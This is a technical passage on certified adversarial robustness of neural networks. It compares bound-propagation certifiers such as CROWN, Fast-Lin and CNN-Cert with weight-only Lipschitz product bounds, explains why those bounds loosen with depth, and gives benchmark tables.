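A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Back-substitution carries the weights on this sum back to the input both through the block and along the connection, then adds the two results, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. For example, suppose the block computes −½·ReLU(x), so that the sum is y = x − ½·ReLU(x), with x between 1 and 2. Back-substitution gives y = ½·x, which ranges over [0.5, 1]. Bounding the two terms separately and adding their ranges gives [0, 1.5]. A product bound has to use the factor 1 + ½ = 1.5, although the slope of y never exceeds 1.

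In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), Wong, Metzen and colleagues derived the same rule from the dual linear program. Their dual network replaces each linear layer with its transpose and reverses the direction of each skip connection.

### Max pooling needs its own relaxation

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window. It is not linear, and unlike the ReLU it depends on several inputs, so the certifier must bound it with one plane above and one below.

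Suppose a max-pooling window holds two values, a between 0 and 4 and b between −1 and 3. CNN-Cert's upper plane is 0.625a + 0.375b + 1.875. Writing max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b) and using the usual upper line for the ReLU gives the same plane. At a = 4 and b = 3, the plane reaches 5.5, although the maximum never exceeds 4.

MaxLin, which Xiao, Ma and colleagues, in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed in 2024, keeps only the input with the highest upper bound. If that input x₁ ranges over [l₁, u₁] and the second-highest upper bound is u₂, the upper plane is

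(u₁ − u₂)/(u₁ − l₁) · (x₁ − l₁) + u₂.

In the example this is a/4 + 3, which never exceeds 4. If l₁ is at least u₂, x₁ is always the maximum, so MaxLin uses it exactly. The lower plane is the input whose range has the highest midpoint, which is a in the example.

The two upper planes have the same average height over the rectangle, 3.5, so comparing volumes does not favor either one. MaxLin's plane is lower where both inputs are large and higher where both are small. Xiao and colleagues report certified radii that are, in the best cases, 111% larger than CNN-Cert's and 62% larger than DeepPoly's. They also prove that when a ReLU layer with the usual upper line comes before the pooling, no other linear upper bound gives a smaller volume for the two layers together than MaxLin's.

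Max pooling can greatly reduce the radius that a method certifies. Boopathy and colleagues tested a small LeNet-type network on MNIST with and without max pooling. CNN-Cert's average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.205 without pooling and 0.065 with it, but the attack needed a larger perturbation with pooling (5.13) than without it (3.78). Attacks give only upper bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation, but these results suggest that pooling made the relaxation looser rather than the network less robust.

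### auto_LiRPA: bounds for any arrangement of layers

Until 2020, researchers derived and programmed the bounds anew for each type of network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a library, auto_LiRPA, that automates this work, just as training software automates the calculation of gradients.

The library treats a network as a graph whose nodes are operations such as convolutions, additions and ReLUs. Each type of operation has one rule for turning weights on its output into weights on its inputs. The algorithm starts at the network's output and processes a node only after processing every node that uses its value. Where several paths meet, it adds their weights, so residual connections need no special treatment. The same procedure works for DenseNet, in which each layer feeds many later ones, and for Transformers.

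### What drives memory and time

As in fully connected networks, most of the computation goes into the pre-activation bounds of the hidden layers, where back-substitution needs a separate row of weights for each neuron. For the layer with 65,536 neurons, the weights on an earlier layer of the same size again take up 17 gigabytes once the patches cover the image. Processing the neurons in batches reduces the memory but not the number of rows. Running a fast method such as IBP first also helps, because the neurons it proves stable can be skipped.

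CNN-Cert's running time grows quickly. On a seven-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, which has 64×64 images and 200 classes, it took about an hour and a half per image on a CPU and certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0003.

auto_LiRPA offers a shortcut that bounds all the hidden layers with IBP and uses back-substitution only for the output. The work is then proportional to the number of classes times that of an ordinary forward pass. For training, Xu and colleagues remove the dependence on the number of classes by bounding the loss, a single number, instead of every margin. Training a WideResNet, a wide residual network, on CIFAR-10 this way took 3.9 times as long as ordinary training and used 22 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of 7. Without the change, the same job ran out of memory.

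A WideResNet trained and certified with this method on ImageNet, with all 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64×64 pixels, classified 16.2% of the test images correctly and was provably robust at ε = 1/255 on 8.7%. That radius is about 13 times CNN-Cert's average on Tiny ImageNet, but this network was trained for certification with the same kind of bound, whereas CNN-Cert's was not.

Wong and colleagues also reduce the computation by estimating the norms in the bound. For ℓ∞ perturbations, each neuron's bound contains the ℓ1 norm of a row v of input weights. If the entries of a random vector c are drawn independently from the standard Cauchy distribution, the median of |v·c| is ‖v‖₁. One pass of c through the network gives v·c for every neuron in a layer without computing any row v. The median of |v·c| over a fixed number of passes, each with a new c, estimates each neuron's norm, so the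 work grows linearly with the number of hidden neurons instead of quadratically. An estimate that is too small would make the bound invalid, so Wong and colleagues use the estimates for training, while a certificate still needs the exact norms.

### The operator norm of a convolution

Memory is hardly a problem for a weight-only bound, since it uses a single number per layer. In ℓ∞ that number is still the largest absolute row sum of the layer's weight matrix, which is 3 for the kernel (2, −1).

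The ℓ2 norm is harder, and a common shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shortcut takes the largest singular value of the kernel arranged as a small matrix with one row per output channel. For the kernel (2, −1) this is √5, or about 2.24, but the full 3×4 matrix of the example has a spectral norm of 2.80. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) observe in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* that the two numbers often differ considerably.

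The shortcut can underestimate a layer's true norm, which can make a certificate invalid. The true norm is never smaller than the shortcut's value, because an input that is zero outside one patch can reach that value at a single output position. It can be larger because neighbouring patches overlap. Each pixel belongs to at most k² patches, so k times the shortcut's value is a safe upper bound, but for a 3×3 kernel this bound may be up to three times too large in every layer.

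Power iteration gives a more accurate value without writing out the matrix, by repeatedly applying the convolution and then the transposed convolution. In the example, the first convolution stretches the starting vector (1, −1, 1, −1) by a factor of 2.60. After one transposed convolution, the next convolution stretches the result by 2.79, close to 2.80. Because the method runs the layer itself, it works with any padding and any stride (the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step). The estimate still approaches the norm from below.

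Sedghi and colleagues compute all the singular values directly, but for a slightly different layer, with a stride of 1 and an image that wraps around, so a kernel reaching past the right edge picks up pixels from the left edge. The Fourier transform then splits the layer's full matrix into one small matrix for each spatial frequency, with as many rows as the layer has channels. The operator norm is the largest singular value of any of these small matrices. For an n×n image with c channels, computing all the singular values this way takes on the order of n²c²(c + log n) operations, compared with n⁶c³ for the full matrix. With the kernel (2, −1) and four pixels, the small matrices are single numbers of size 1, √5, 3 and √5, so the norm is 3.

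Most networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that the Fourier decomposition then fails, and *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) adjusts the singular values of the wrap-around layer to approximate those of the zero-padded one. A certificate needs an upper bound, and applying the Fourier method to an image enlarged by k − 1 pixels in each direction gives one. If the extra pixels are zero, wrapping around brings in only zeros, so the real layer's outputs are a subset of the enlarged layer's outputs.

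On most of the networks that Boopathy and colleagues tested, the product bound certified far less than CNN-Cert. The exception was a four-layer MNIST network with batch normalisation, where the product bound's average ℓ2 radius was 0.302 and CNN-Cert's was 0.033. Dividing 0.302 by 28 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0108, slightly larger than CNN-Cert's 0.0105. Without batch normalisation, CNN-Cert had the larger ℓ2 radius, 0.179 compared with 0.049 for the product bound.

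## Why do weight-only bounds grow loose with depth?

Near almost every input, a ReLU network is a linear function, because a small enough change to the input leaves every neuron on or off as it was. The matrix of this linear function, the Jacobian, is the product that SeqLip starts from:

J(x) = W_N·D_{N−1}·W_{N−1}·…·D₁·W₁.

The ones and zeros in the diagonal matrices D mark which neurons are on at x. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of J(x) over all inputs where the network is differentiable.

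The product bound follows from this formula by taking the norm of each factor separately and replacing the norm of every D by 1. Neither step can lower the result. In ℓ2, the result stays the same only if a single perturbation meets the worst case at every layer. W₁ must stretch it by the full spectral norm, all of the stretched length must fall on neurons that are on, and the resulting vector must point in exactly the direction that W₂ stretches most, and so on up to the output. Some input must also switch on the right neurons in every layer.

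Kuang and colleagues prove that the product bound is exact for a single layer with almost any square weight matrix followed by ReLUs. The bound can become loose when a second weight matrix follows, because the input change that the first layer amplifies most may not produce the change that the second amplifies most. Each further layer adds another possible mismatch.

A small network shows how much can go missing. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, give the function

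f(x) = −ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(2·x1 − x2).

The first two terms always add up to x2 − x1, since one of their neurons is on exactly when the other is off. So f(x) is x1 where 2·x1 is larger than x2, and x2 − x1 everywhere else. The two gradients have lengths 1 and √2, so the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is √2, or about 1.41. The spectral norms of the weight matrices are 2.96 and 1.73, and their product is 5.13.

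If we search all eight on/off patterns for the steepest slope, as SeqLip does, we get 2.83. That slope belongs to the pattern with the first two neurons on and the third off. No input produces this pattern here, but with biases of 1, 1 and −1 it would occur at (0, 0). A method that ignores biases therefore cannot go below 2.83. Ignoring the biases raises the bound from 1.41 to 2.83, and taking norms separately raises it from 2.83 to 5.13.

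### Worst directions rarely line up

The first loss is easy to calculate for random layers. ReLU networks are commonly initialized with independent Gaussian weights of mean zero and variance 2/n, where each weight matrix is n × n. For large n, the spectral norm of such a matrix is close to 2√2, or 2.83, so the product of the norms is about 181 after 5 layers and 32,768 after 10.

When an actual signal a passes through one layer, each of the n entries of Wa has variance 2‖a‖²/n, so the mean squared length of Wa is 2‖a‖². W therefore typically stretches the signal by √2, half of the worst-case stretch. The entries are as likely to be negative as positive, so the ReLU removes half of the squared length on average. The layer's output then has the same mean squared length as its input, and this holds at any depth.

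The factor of 2√2 per layer therefore splits into a factor of 2 for the direction and a factor of √2 for the neurons that are off. Over ten layers, these factors grow to 1,024 and 32, for a combined factor of 32,768.

Making the weights smaller leaves the certified radius just as small. With entries of variance 1/(4n), every spectral norm is close to 1 and so is their product, whatever the depth, but the signal shrinks by a factor of 2.83 at each layer and the margin shrinks with it.

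A perturbation behaves like the signal, at least when its direction does not depend on the weights. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows that, at a fixed non-zero input, each neuron in a random ReLU network is active or inactive with equal probability, independently of the others. If the width is at least on the order of the depth squared, up to a logarithmic factor, then with high probability a perturbation in a fixed direction has between 0.5 and 2.7 times its original length after passing through all the hidden layers.

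### How fast the true constant grows

An attacker does not have to pick a direction in advance, so the global constant has to cover the worst direction as well as the worst input. The constant could in principle grow much faster than the typical signal. Two groups of theorems establish how fast it grows in random networks with d inputs, k hidden layers of n neurons each, and one output whose weights have variance 1.

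For one hidden layer, Geuchen and colleagues proved in 2023 that the ℓ2 constant is of order √d, with upper and lower bounds that differ only by a fixed factor. For deeper networks they had a lower bound of √d/4, but their upper bound on the average constant still contained the factor (2√2)^k. This factor has the same origin as in the calculation above, because their proof controls the hidden layers through the product of the spectral norms.

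The later paper by Dirksen and colleagues removes it. For very wide networks without biases, the ℓ2 constant is of order

√(d·(1 + ln k)),

again with matching bounds from above and below. Between one hidden layer and ten, this expression grows by a factor of 1.8. The product bound grows by a factor of about 11,600.

Their proof bounds the norm of the hidden layers' Jacobian without ever multiplying the norms of the layers. It considers the Jacobian only at a finite set of inputs, dense enough that every input direction is close to one of them, and bounds its norm at each by a constant that does not depend on depth. Few neurons switch between neighbouring inputs, so the Jacobian cannot change much between them.

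Width also adds to the excess. The last row of weights has a Euclidean norm of about √n, which is a factor in the product bound. The true constant contains √d instead, because the perturbation has only d dimensions. In a network 100 times as wide as its input, this makes the product bound too large by another factor of about 10.

The upper bound in these theorems requires a width of at least d·k⁴·(1 + ln k)², times a constant of 1 or more. With 784 inputs and ten hidden layers, that is over 80 million neurons per layer. The logarithmic growth is therefore proven only for networks far wider than those used in practice. The upper bound is also weaker if the biases are drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian. It then becomes √d·(√k + √(ln n)) up to a constant, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

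Multiplying all the weight matrices first and taking a single norm, as if the ReLUs were not there, avoids the product of norms but does not give a valid bound. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has slope 1 between 0 and 1, but without its ReLUs it is the constant 1, which has slope 0. Geuchen and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons can exceed that of its linear counterpart by any factor. With one hidden layer, the ReLU network's constant is always at least half the linear network's, but with two it can be zero when the linear network's is not. ReLUs can break up cancellations between weights as well as remove slopes, so multiplying the matrices first requires knowing which neurons are on.

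### Neurons that are off, and the biases that switch them

In the product bound, every neuron counts as on. The most extreme example from Kuang and colleagues has just two neurons:

y = ReLU(1000·x) and z = ReLU(−1000·y).

The product bound is 10⁶. Since y is never negative, the second neuron is always off, so z is always zero and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

Rescaling the neurons cannot tighten the bound here, because the product of the two weights stays the same. LipSDP cannot tighten it either, because it ignores biases. If the second neuron had a bias of 1, the slope would be −10⁶ for x between 0 and 0.000001, so a bound valid for all biases must be at least 10⁶.

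Biases also decide whether neurons add up or cancel out. Take an even number m of neurons with one input,

−ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) − ReLU(x + b₃) + …,

with alternating signs. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √m, so the product bound is m. If all the biases are 1, the terms cancel in pairs and the function is zero everywhere. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the slope between −1 and 1 is −m/2. With 100 neurons, the product bound is 100 in both cases, while the true constant is 0 in one and 50 in the other. Any method that looks only at the weight matrices has to return at least 50 for both.

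Kuang and colleagues conclude that ignoring the biases can loosen the bound by a factor proportional to the width at each layer, and so by a factor exponential in the depth. Their examples are specially constructed, and the effect is smaller in random networks. Dirksen and colleagues observe that setting all the biases to zero never raises the Lipschitz constant. For large enough inputs, any ReLU network behaves like its version without biases, so all the slopes of that version also occur, at least approximately, in the original. In random networks, the biases can raise the constant above its zero-bias value by no more than the modest factors in the upper bound.

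A bound that ignores biases must hold for all biases, including ones tailored to the weights. For every on/off pattern, some biases produce that pattern at some input. The bound therefore cannot be lower than the largest norm of J over all patterns, including those that never occur in the actual network.

On the random layers above, this floor grows exponentially with depth, although the typical signal does not grow. If we leave on only the neurons in each layer whose signal has the same sign as the next layer's worst direction, a rough calculation gives growth by a factor of about 1.27 per layer, or 11 after ten layers. A better choice of neurons could give more.

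Using the biases brings a new difficulty, because one then has to know which values the neurons can reach. Another example from Kuang and colleagues is a neuron of the form

α·ReLU(c₂ − c₁ − ReLU(v − c₁)),

where v is the value of an earlier neuron and α is, say, a million. The slope with respect to v is −α when v lies between c₁ and c₂, and zero otherwise. The sensitivity of the network therefore depends on whether any input at all can bring v into that interval. In general this is NP-hard to decide.

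### Rescaling and uneven layers

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, can change the product of the layers' norms but not the function. A deep network has one such free scale for every hidden neuron, and training won't necessarily find the scales that minimize the product.

A related cause is that a layer can stretch some directions much more than others. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer divides the first coordinate by 10. Together they leave the input unchanged, but the product of their norms is 10. Five such pairs in a row also leave the input unchanged, but the product of the norms is 100,000.

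Kuang and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks without ReLUs. If the square weight matrices multiply to the identity, the product bound equals the true Lipschitz constant of 1 only if every matrix stretches all directions equally. In the example with two coordinates, rescaling the neurons would make the bound exact because each stretched direction is a single neuron, but rescaling generally can't do this when the stretched directions are mixtures of neurons.

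The square random layers are uneven in this way, with singular values from nearly 0 to 2.83. If we replaced each layer with a rotation multiplied by √2, its spectral norm would drop to √2, and the product after ten layers would be 32 instead of 32,768. The only remaining looseness would come from the switched-off neurons.

### A constant factor at every layer

Even if these losses are small at each layer, they multiply with depth. If each layer makes the bound too large by a factor c, then N layers make it too large by c^N, and the certified radius is too small by the same factor.

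| Excess per layer | After 3 layers | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 117 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 58 | 6 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2.83 | 23 | 32,768 | 4 × 10²² |

This is why the product bound can be reasonably tight on a network with two or three layers and useless on one with fifty. Kuang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the bound was too large by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰.

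Khromov and Singh found an even larger gap in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023). They used the largest Jacobian norm over many inputs as a lower bound on the global Lipschitz constant. For ResNet50, a residual network with 50 layers, they computed it over 200,000 ImageNet pictures. The product bound was larger than this lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 6.3 per layer if spread evenly over 50 layers. The product was already around 10²⁷ before any training, which they attribute to exponential growth with depth.

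Sampling can miss steep places, so the true constant may be well above the largest sampled value. Khromov and Singh tested this on the smaller ResNet18 by blending the 1,000 training pictures with the largest Jacobian norms into a million new inputs. The norms at the blended inputs were higher overall, but by less than a factor of two. This makes it unlikely that slopes near real pictures come anywhere close to the product bound, although there could still be a much steeper slope among inputs that look nothing like photographs.

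One classifier had only two inputs, so the whole input square could be sampled with a million points. The steepest slope found was 144.2, compared with 135.8 at the training points. For this shallow problem, the product bound was 389.1, less than three times the sampled maximum.

### Global constants and ℓ∞ radii

Even the exact global Lipschitz constant may be much larger than the slope near a given input. In the two-input classifier, the output changed fastest near the decision boundary, so an input far from the boundary may have a large margin and a small slope around it.

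How much looseness comes from using a global constant instead of a local one depends on the norm. For wide random networks without biases, Dirksen and colleagues find that the gradient at a fixed input has a Euclidean length of order √d, and that the global ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is larger only by a factor of order √(1 + ln k). Almost all of the product bound's excess in these networks therefore comes from overestimating the global constant, rather than from using a global constant in place of a local one.

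For ℓ1 perturbations, the slope at an input is the largest entry of the gradient, which is only of order √(ln d), while the global constant remains of order √(d·(1 + ln k)). With 784 inputs, √d is 28 and √(ln d) is 2.6, so the steepest slope anywhere is about 11 times the slope at a typical input, ignoring constants and the effect of depth. Computing the global constant more accurately could not remove this factor.

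Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius means dividing by √d. For global constants, this loss can reflect the network's actual sensitivity. In the same random networks, the ℓ∞ constant is √d times the ℓ2 constant, up to a fixed factor, so even a perfect ℓ∞ method would improve little on the division. The same holds for the gradient at a single input, whose ℓ1 norm is of order d. When hundreds of pixels have similar influence, changing each one slightly is a powerful attack, and a per-input certifier has to allow for it too.

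The division gives a loose ℓ∞ bound when only a few coordinates matter. The example network from the first section has an exact distortion of 0.5 in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, because its margin near x0 depends only on x1. Dividing even a perfect ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 by √2 would therefore certify an ℓ∞ distortion of only 0.35.

In random networks, multiplying the row-sum norms directly gives a much looser bound than using the spectral norms. The absolute values in a row of a random layer add up to about 1.13·√n on average. For n = 784 this is 31.6 per layer, so the product of the row-sum norms over five layers is at least about 31 million. The product of the spectral norms is 181, or about 5,070 with the factor of √784 included.

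### What better weight-only methods recover

On the three-layer MNIST network of Kuang and colleagues, the product bound of 26.78 fell to 21.94 after rescaling and to 17.88 with ECLipsE.

ECLipsE therefore removed a factor of 1.5 in total, or 1.14 per weight matrix. Kuang and colleagues trained this network by ordinary gradient descent with momentum. On networks they trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, rescaling did almost as well as ECLipsE. They did not report the true constant, so we can't tell from these figures how much excess is left.

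Rescaling removes only the looseness that comes from the scales of the neurons. LipSDP and ECLipsE also remove some of the looseness caused by misaligned layers. None of these methods uses the biases, the values that neurons can actually reach, or the position of the input.

For deep networks, the recovered part looks small. In the random-network experiments in the section on weight-only bounds, ECLipsE's result at 100 layers was still 56% of the product bound, an improvement of about 0.6% per layer. Those networks may not exactly match the random layers in this section, but an improvement that small would barely reduce an excess of around 2.83 per layer.

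### What pre-activation bounds avoid, and what they do not

A per-input certifier computes the range of every neuron near the actual input, which removes or reduces most of the losses above. For example, interval bound propagation easily shows that the output of the two-neuron network with the bound of 10⁶ cannot change. For any input and radius, the range it computes for y contains no negative values, so the second neuron is always off.

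Biases enter the calculation through the pre-activation bounds l and u. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its l and u by the same number, which leaves the slopes of the bounding lines unchanged. Fast-Lin and CROWN therefore return the same radius however the neurons are rescaled. Back-substitution also preserves cancellations between layers that interval bound propagation loses.

In the three-neuron function of Geuchen and colleagues, all three neurons are stable within a Euclidean distance of 0.7 of the input (2, 1), so a per-input certifier finds the exact slope there, 1. The global Lipschitz constant is 1.41, the best bound that ignores the biases is 2.83, and the product of the layers' weight norms is 5.13.

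Semidefinite methods can use the same information, as ECLipsE-Gen-Local does, but Xu and Sivaranjani note that earlier work on speeding up these methods estimated only global Lipschitz constants.

All of this depends on the ball being small. Kuang and colleagues note that for small enough radii one can compute a local Lipschitz constant to any accuracy in polynomial time, but that bound propagation becomes uninformative on large domains. On a large ball, the neurons' ranges give little information about which of them are on.

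Pre-activation bounds also describe each neuron separately. For the same input (2, 1), but with a Euclidean radius of 1, the first two neurons have the ranges [−0.41, 2.41] and [−2.41, 0.41], so both are unstable. Their terms still add up to exactly x2 − x1, and the true minimum of f in the ball is 1. Fast-Lin bounds each ReLU with its own lines and proves only that f(x) ≥ x1 − 0.354, a lower bound of 0.646. No other choice of slopes for the lower lines improves it. The bound is loose because the two ranges omit that one neuron is on exactly when the other is off. The same omission accounts for the gap between 2.83 and 1.41 in the weight-only calculation.

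In a deeper network, the extra 0.354 would widen the pre-activation bounds of the next layer. Wider bounds make more neurons unstable and push the lines around each unstable neuron further apart, so the errors of a per-input certifier can also build up from layer to layer.

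## How far apart are the two kinds of bound when measured?

The most direct comparison dates from 2018, when Weng and colleagues computed the product bound, Fast-Lip and Fast-Lin on six fully connected networks. Three were for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, and they had two to seven layers with 1,024 or 2,048 neurons per hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN on these networks that year, with the same 100 test images and the same randomly chosen rival classes. The radii below are averages over those images.

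### In ℓ∞, much depends on how one computes the product bound

Both papers compute the ℓ∞ product bound directly from the row-sum norm of every layer. The third column of the table, which is not in the papers, gives their reported ℓ2 radii for the product bound divided by √d. This divisor is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values.

| Network | Product bound, row-sum norms | Product bound, ℓ2 radius ÷ √d | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
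|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.00263 | 0.01436 | 0.02512 | 0.03083 | 0.03353 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.00007 | 0.00365 | 0.01236 | 0.02216 | 0.02576 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.00001 | 0.00633 | 0.00264 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | below 0.000005 | 0.00006 | 0.00030 | 0.00170 | 0.00212 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | below 0.000005 | 0.00019 | 0.00007 | 0.00090 | 0.00114 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | below 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 |

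When the product bound uses row-sum norms, Fast-Lin's radius is 12 times as large as the product bound's for two layers and about 300 times as large for three. From five layers on, the product bound's radius rounds to zero at the five decimal places the papers report.

Dividing by √d gives a much larger radius on every network where the two product bounds can be compared. On the four-layer network it gives 0.00633 instead of 0.00001, which makes Fast-Lin's radius only 1.3 times as large rather than several hundred times. The published ℓ∞ columns therefore overstate the gap between the two kinds of bound, because a good part of it comes from using a poor norm inside the network. With seven layers, though, CROWN still certifies a radius about 320 times as large as the better of the two product bounds.

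The per-input methods have a larger advantage in ℓ1. An ℓ2 radius is also a valid ℓ1 radius, so the product bound certifies at least 0.402, 0.102 and 0.177 on the three MNIST networks, while CROWN certifies 4.18, 3.00 and 1.88. On the seven-layer network, the ratio between the two radii is about 3,800. Neither paper tried a slightly better weight-only bound that measures the input in ℓ1 and everything after it in ℓ2. The first layer's factor would then be the Euclidean length of its longest column, which never exceeds its spectral norm.

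### In ℓ2, the gap is smaller and irregular

| Network | Product bound | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN | CROWN ÷ product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.402 | 0.590 | 0.633 | 0.685 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.102 | 0.270 | 0.439 | 0.508 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.177 | 0.065 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.0033 | 0.0142 | 0.0765 | 0.0953 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.0108 | 0.0033 | 0.0413 | 0.0525 | 4.9 |
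| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.0003 | 0.0041 | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 260 |

The last column falls from three layers to four and again from five to six, so depth alone does not determine its values. The product bound certifies a larger radius on the four-layer network than on the three-layer one, although every per-input method certifies a smaller radius.

The likely reason is training. For each network, Weng and colleagues tried five learning rates and five strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and kept the combination with the best validation accuracy. The strongest weight decay was 10,000 times the weakest. Two networks that differ by one layer may therefore also have weights of very different sizes, and the product bound is very sensitive to weight size. The paper does not list the chosen settings, so readers cannot separate the effects of depth and training. The dataset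 and the width also change. The five- and six-layer networks have 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, while the seven-layer one has 1,024. The table is good evidence that the gap can become enormous in deep networks, but it does not show how much the gap grows with each layer.

Weng and colleagues write that Fast-Lip outperforms the product bound because Fast-Lip bounds a local Lipschitz constant, while the product bound bounds a global one. Their ℓ2 results contain two exceptions, a four-layer network where the product bound's radius is 2.7 times Fast-Lip's and a six-layer network where it is 3.3 times as large. Both exceptions carry over to ℓ∞ after division by √d.

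Fast-Lip is also a per-input certifier, so using the input does not by itself guarantee a better bound. Treating neurons or coordinates separately can loosen the bound more than using the input tightens it. CROWN's bound is better than the product bound in every average that Zhang and colleagues report, but by only 29% on the four-layer network.

### The choice of rival class

Both papers repeat the experiment with two other rival classes: the one with the second-highest score (the runner-up) and the one with the lowest score (the least likely class). The ℓ2 radii on the four-layer MNIST network are as follows.

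| Rival class | Product bound | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.110 | 0.052 | 0.163 | 0.196 |
| Random | 0.177 | 0.065 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| Least likely | 0.237 | 0.074 | 0.207 | 0.251 |

Against the least likely class, the product bound beats Fast-Lin by 15% and comes within 6% of CROWN.

The product bound's radius is proportional to the margin. A per-input certifier's radius is not, because its relaxation loosens as the ball grows. When the target changes from the runner-up to the least likely class, the product bound's radius grows by 115% and CROWN's by only 28%. The distance at which the attack succeeds roughly doubles, so the weight-only bound tracks the differences between classes more closely here, though its radius is further below the attack distance than CROWN's.

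A real certificate must hold against every rival class, so the rival with the smallest radius sets the limit, and that is usually the runner-up or close to it. Random rival classes therefore make the product bound look slightly better. For the three-layer MNIST network, Weng and colleagues also report the radius that holds against all rivals. In ℓ2, Fast-Lin certifies 0.354 and the product bound 0.065, a ratio of 5.4, compared with 4.3 for random rivals.

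An average over 100 images also does not show which bound is tighter on each image. Where the averages are as close as 0.189 and 0.177, the product bound is probably tighter than Fast-Lin's on many of the large-margin images.

### Why per-neuron ranges suit ℓ∞ better than ℓ2

Two neurons are enough to put the product bound ahead of both Fast-Lip and Fast-Lin. Consider

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

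at x0 = (0, 0), with perturbations measured in ℓ2. The steepest slope is 2, where both neurons are on, and moving to (0.5, 0) brings the margin to zero. The exact distortion is 0.5. The spectral norms of both weight matrices are √2, so their product is 2 and the product bound certifies exactly 0.5.

Fast-Lip bounds the two partial derivatives separately. The derivative with respect to x1 can reach a size of 2, when both neurons are on, and the derivative with respect to x2 can reach a size of 1, when only one neuron is on. Fast-Lip combines these bounds into the vector (2, 1), whose length is 2.24, and certifies a radius of 0.447. No on/off pattern produces that vector, because the derivative with respect to x2 is zero when both neurons are on.

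Fast-Lin certifies only 0.414, and its loss has a different cause, which is easier to see with more neurons. Take again the function on which Fast-Lip was exact in ℓ1,

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − … − ReLU(xₙ)

at x0 = 0. In an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, each neuron ranges over [−ε, ε], so Fast-Lin replaces each ReLU by its upper line, ½(xᵢ + ε). The n constants add up to nε/2, and the sloped parts can add another √n·ε/2. The bound on the margin is therefore

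1 − ½(n + √n)·ε.

The true minimum is 1 − √n·ε, because a perturbation of Euclidean length ε cannot raise every coordinate by ε. With 100 neurons, the exact distortion is 0.1 and Fast-Lin certifies 0.018. CROWN and the linear program do no better, since both use the same upper line. The product bound is exact again, because the first weight matrix is the identity and the last row has length √n, which gives a radius of 1/√n, or 0.1.

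Together, the ranges [−ε, ε] describe a cube whose corners lie √n·ε from the centre. When n is 100, that is ten times as far as the ball reaches. Fast-Lin uses the ball itself in the dual-norm formula at the end, but by then it has already added up the constants as if the input could be at a corner of the cube. In ℓ∞ the ball is the cube, and Fast-Lin is exact on the same function.

Bounding all the neurons together recovers the loss. Each ReLU(xᵢ) equals xᵢ/2 + |xᵢ|/2, and in the ball the absolute values |xᵢ| add up to at most √n·ε. So

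ReLU(x1) + … + ReLU(xₙ) ≤ ½(x1 + … + xₙ) + ½√n·ε.

The slopes are the same as Fast-Lin's, but the constant is smaller by a factor of √n, and the resulting bound on the margin is the true minimum. Because the right-hand side is still linear, it could replace the separate upper lines in back-substitution.

In a deeper network, this requires a limit on how far a whole layer's values can move in Euclidean distance, as well as the range of each neuron. One such limit is ε times the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms. A weight-only bound can therefore help a per-input certifier in ℓ2.

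The largest measured advantage for a weight-only bound is still on the convolutional network with batch normalisation, where the product bound gave an ℓ2 radius nine times as large as CNN-Cert's.

### CROWN against Fast-Lin and linear programming

The differences among per-input certifiers that bound the margin are modest compared with these gaps. In the main benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, CROWN's radii are 19% to 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on the four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. In their full results, which cover all six networks, three norms and three rival classes, the gain is 8% to 10% on two layers, 15% to 17% on three, 18% to 22% on four, and 21% to 28% on five or more. Better lines in one layer also narrow the ranges in the next, so CROWN's advantage can grow with depth, as errors do.

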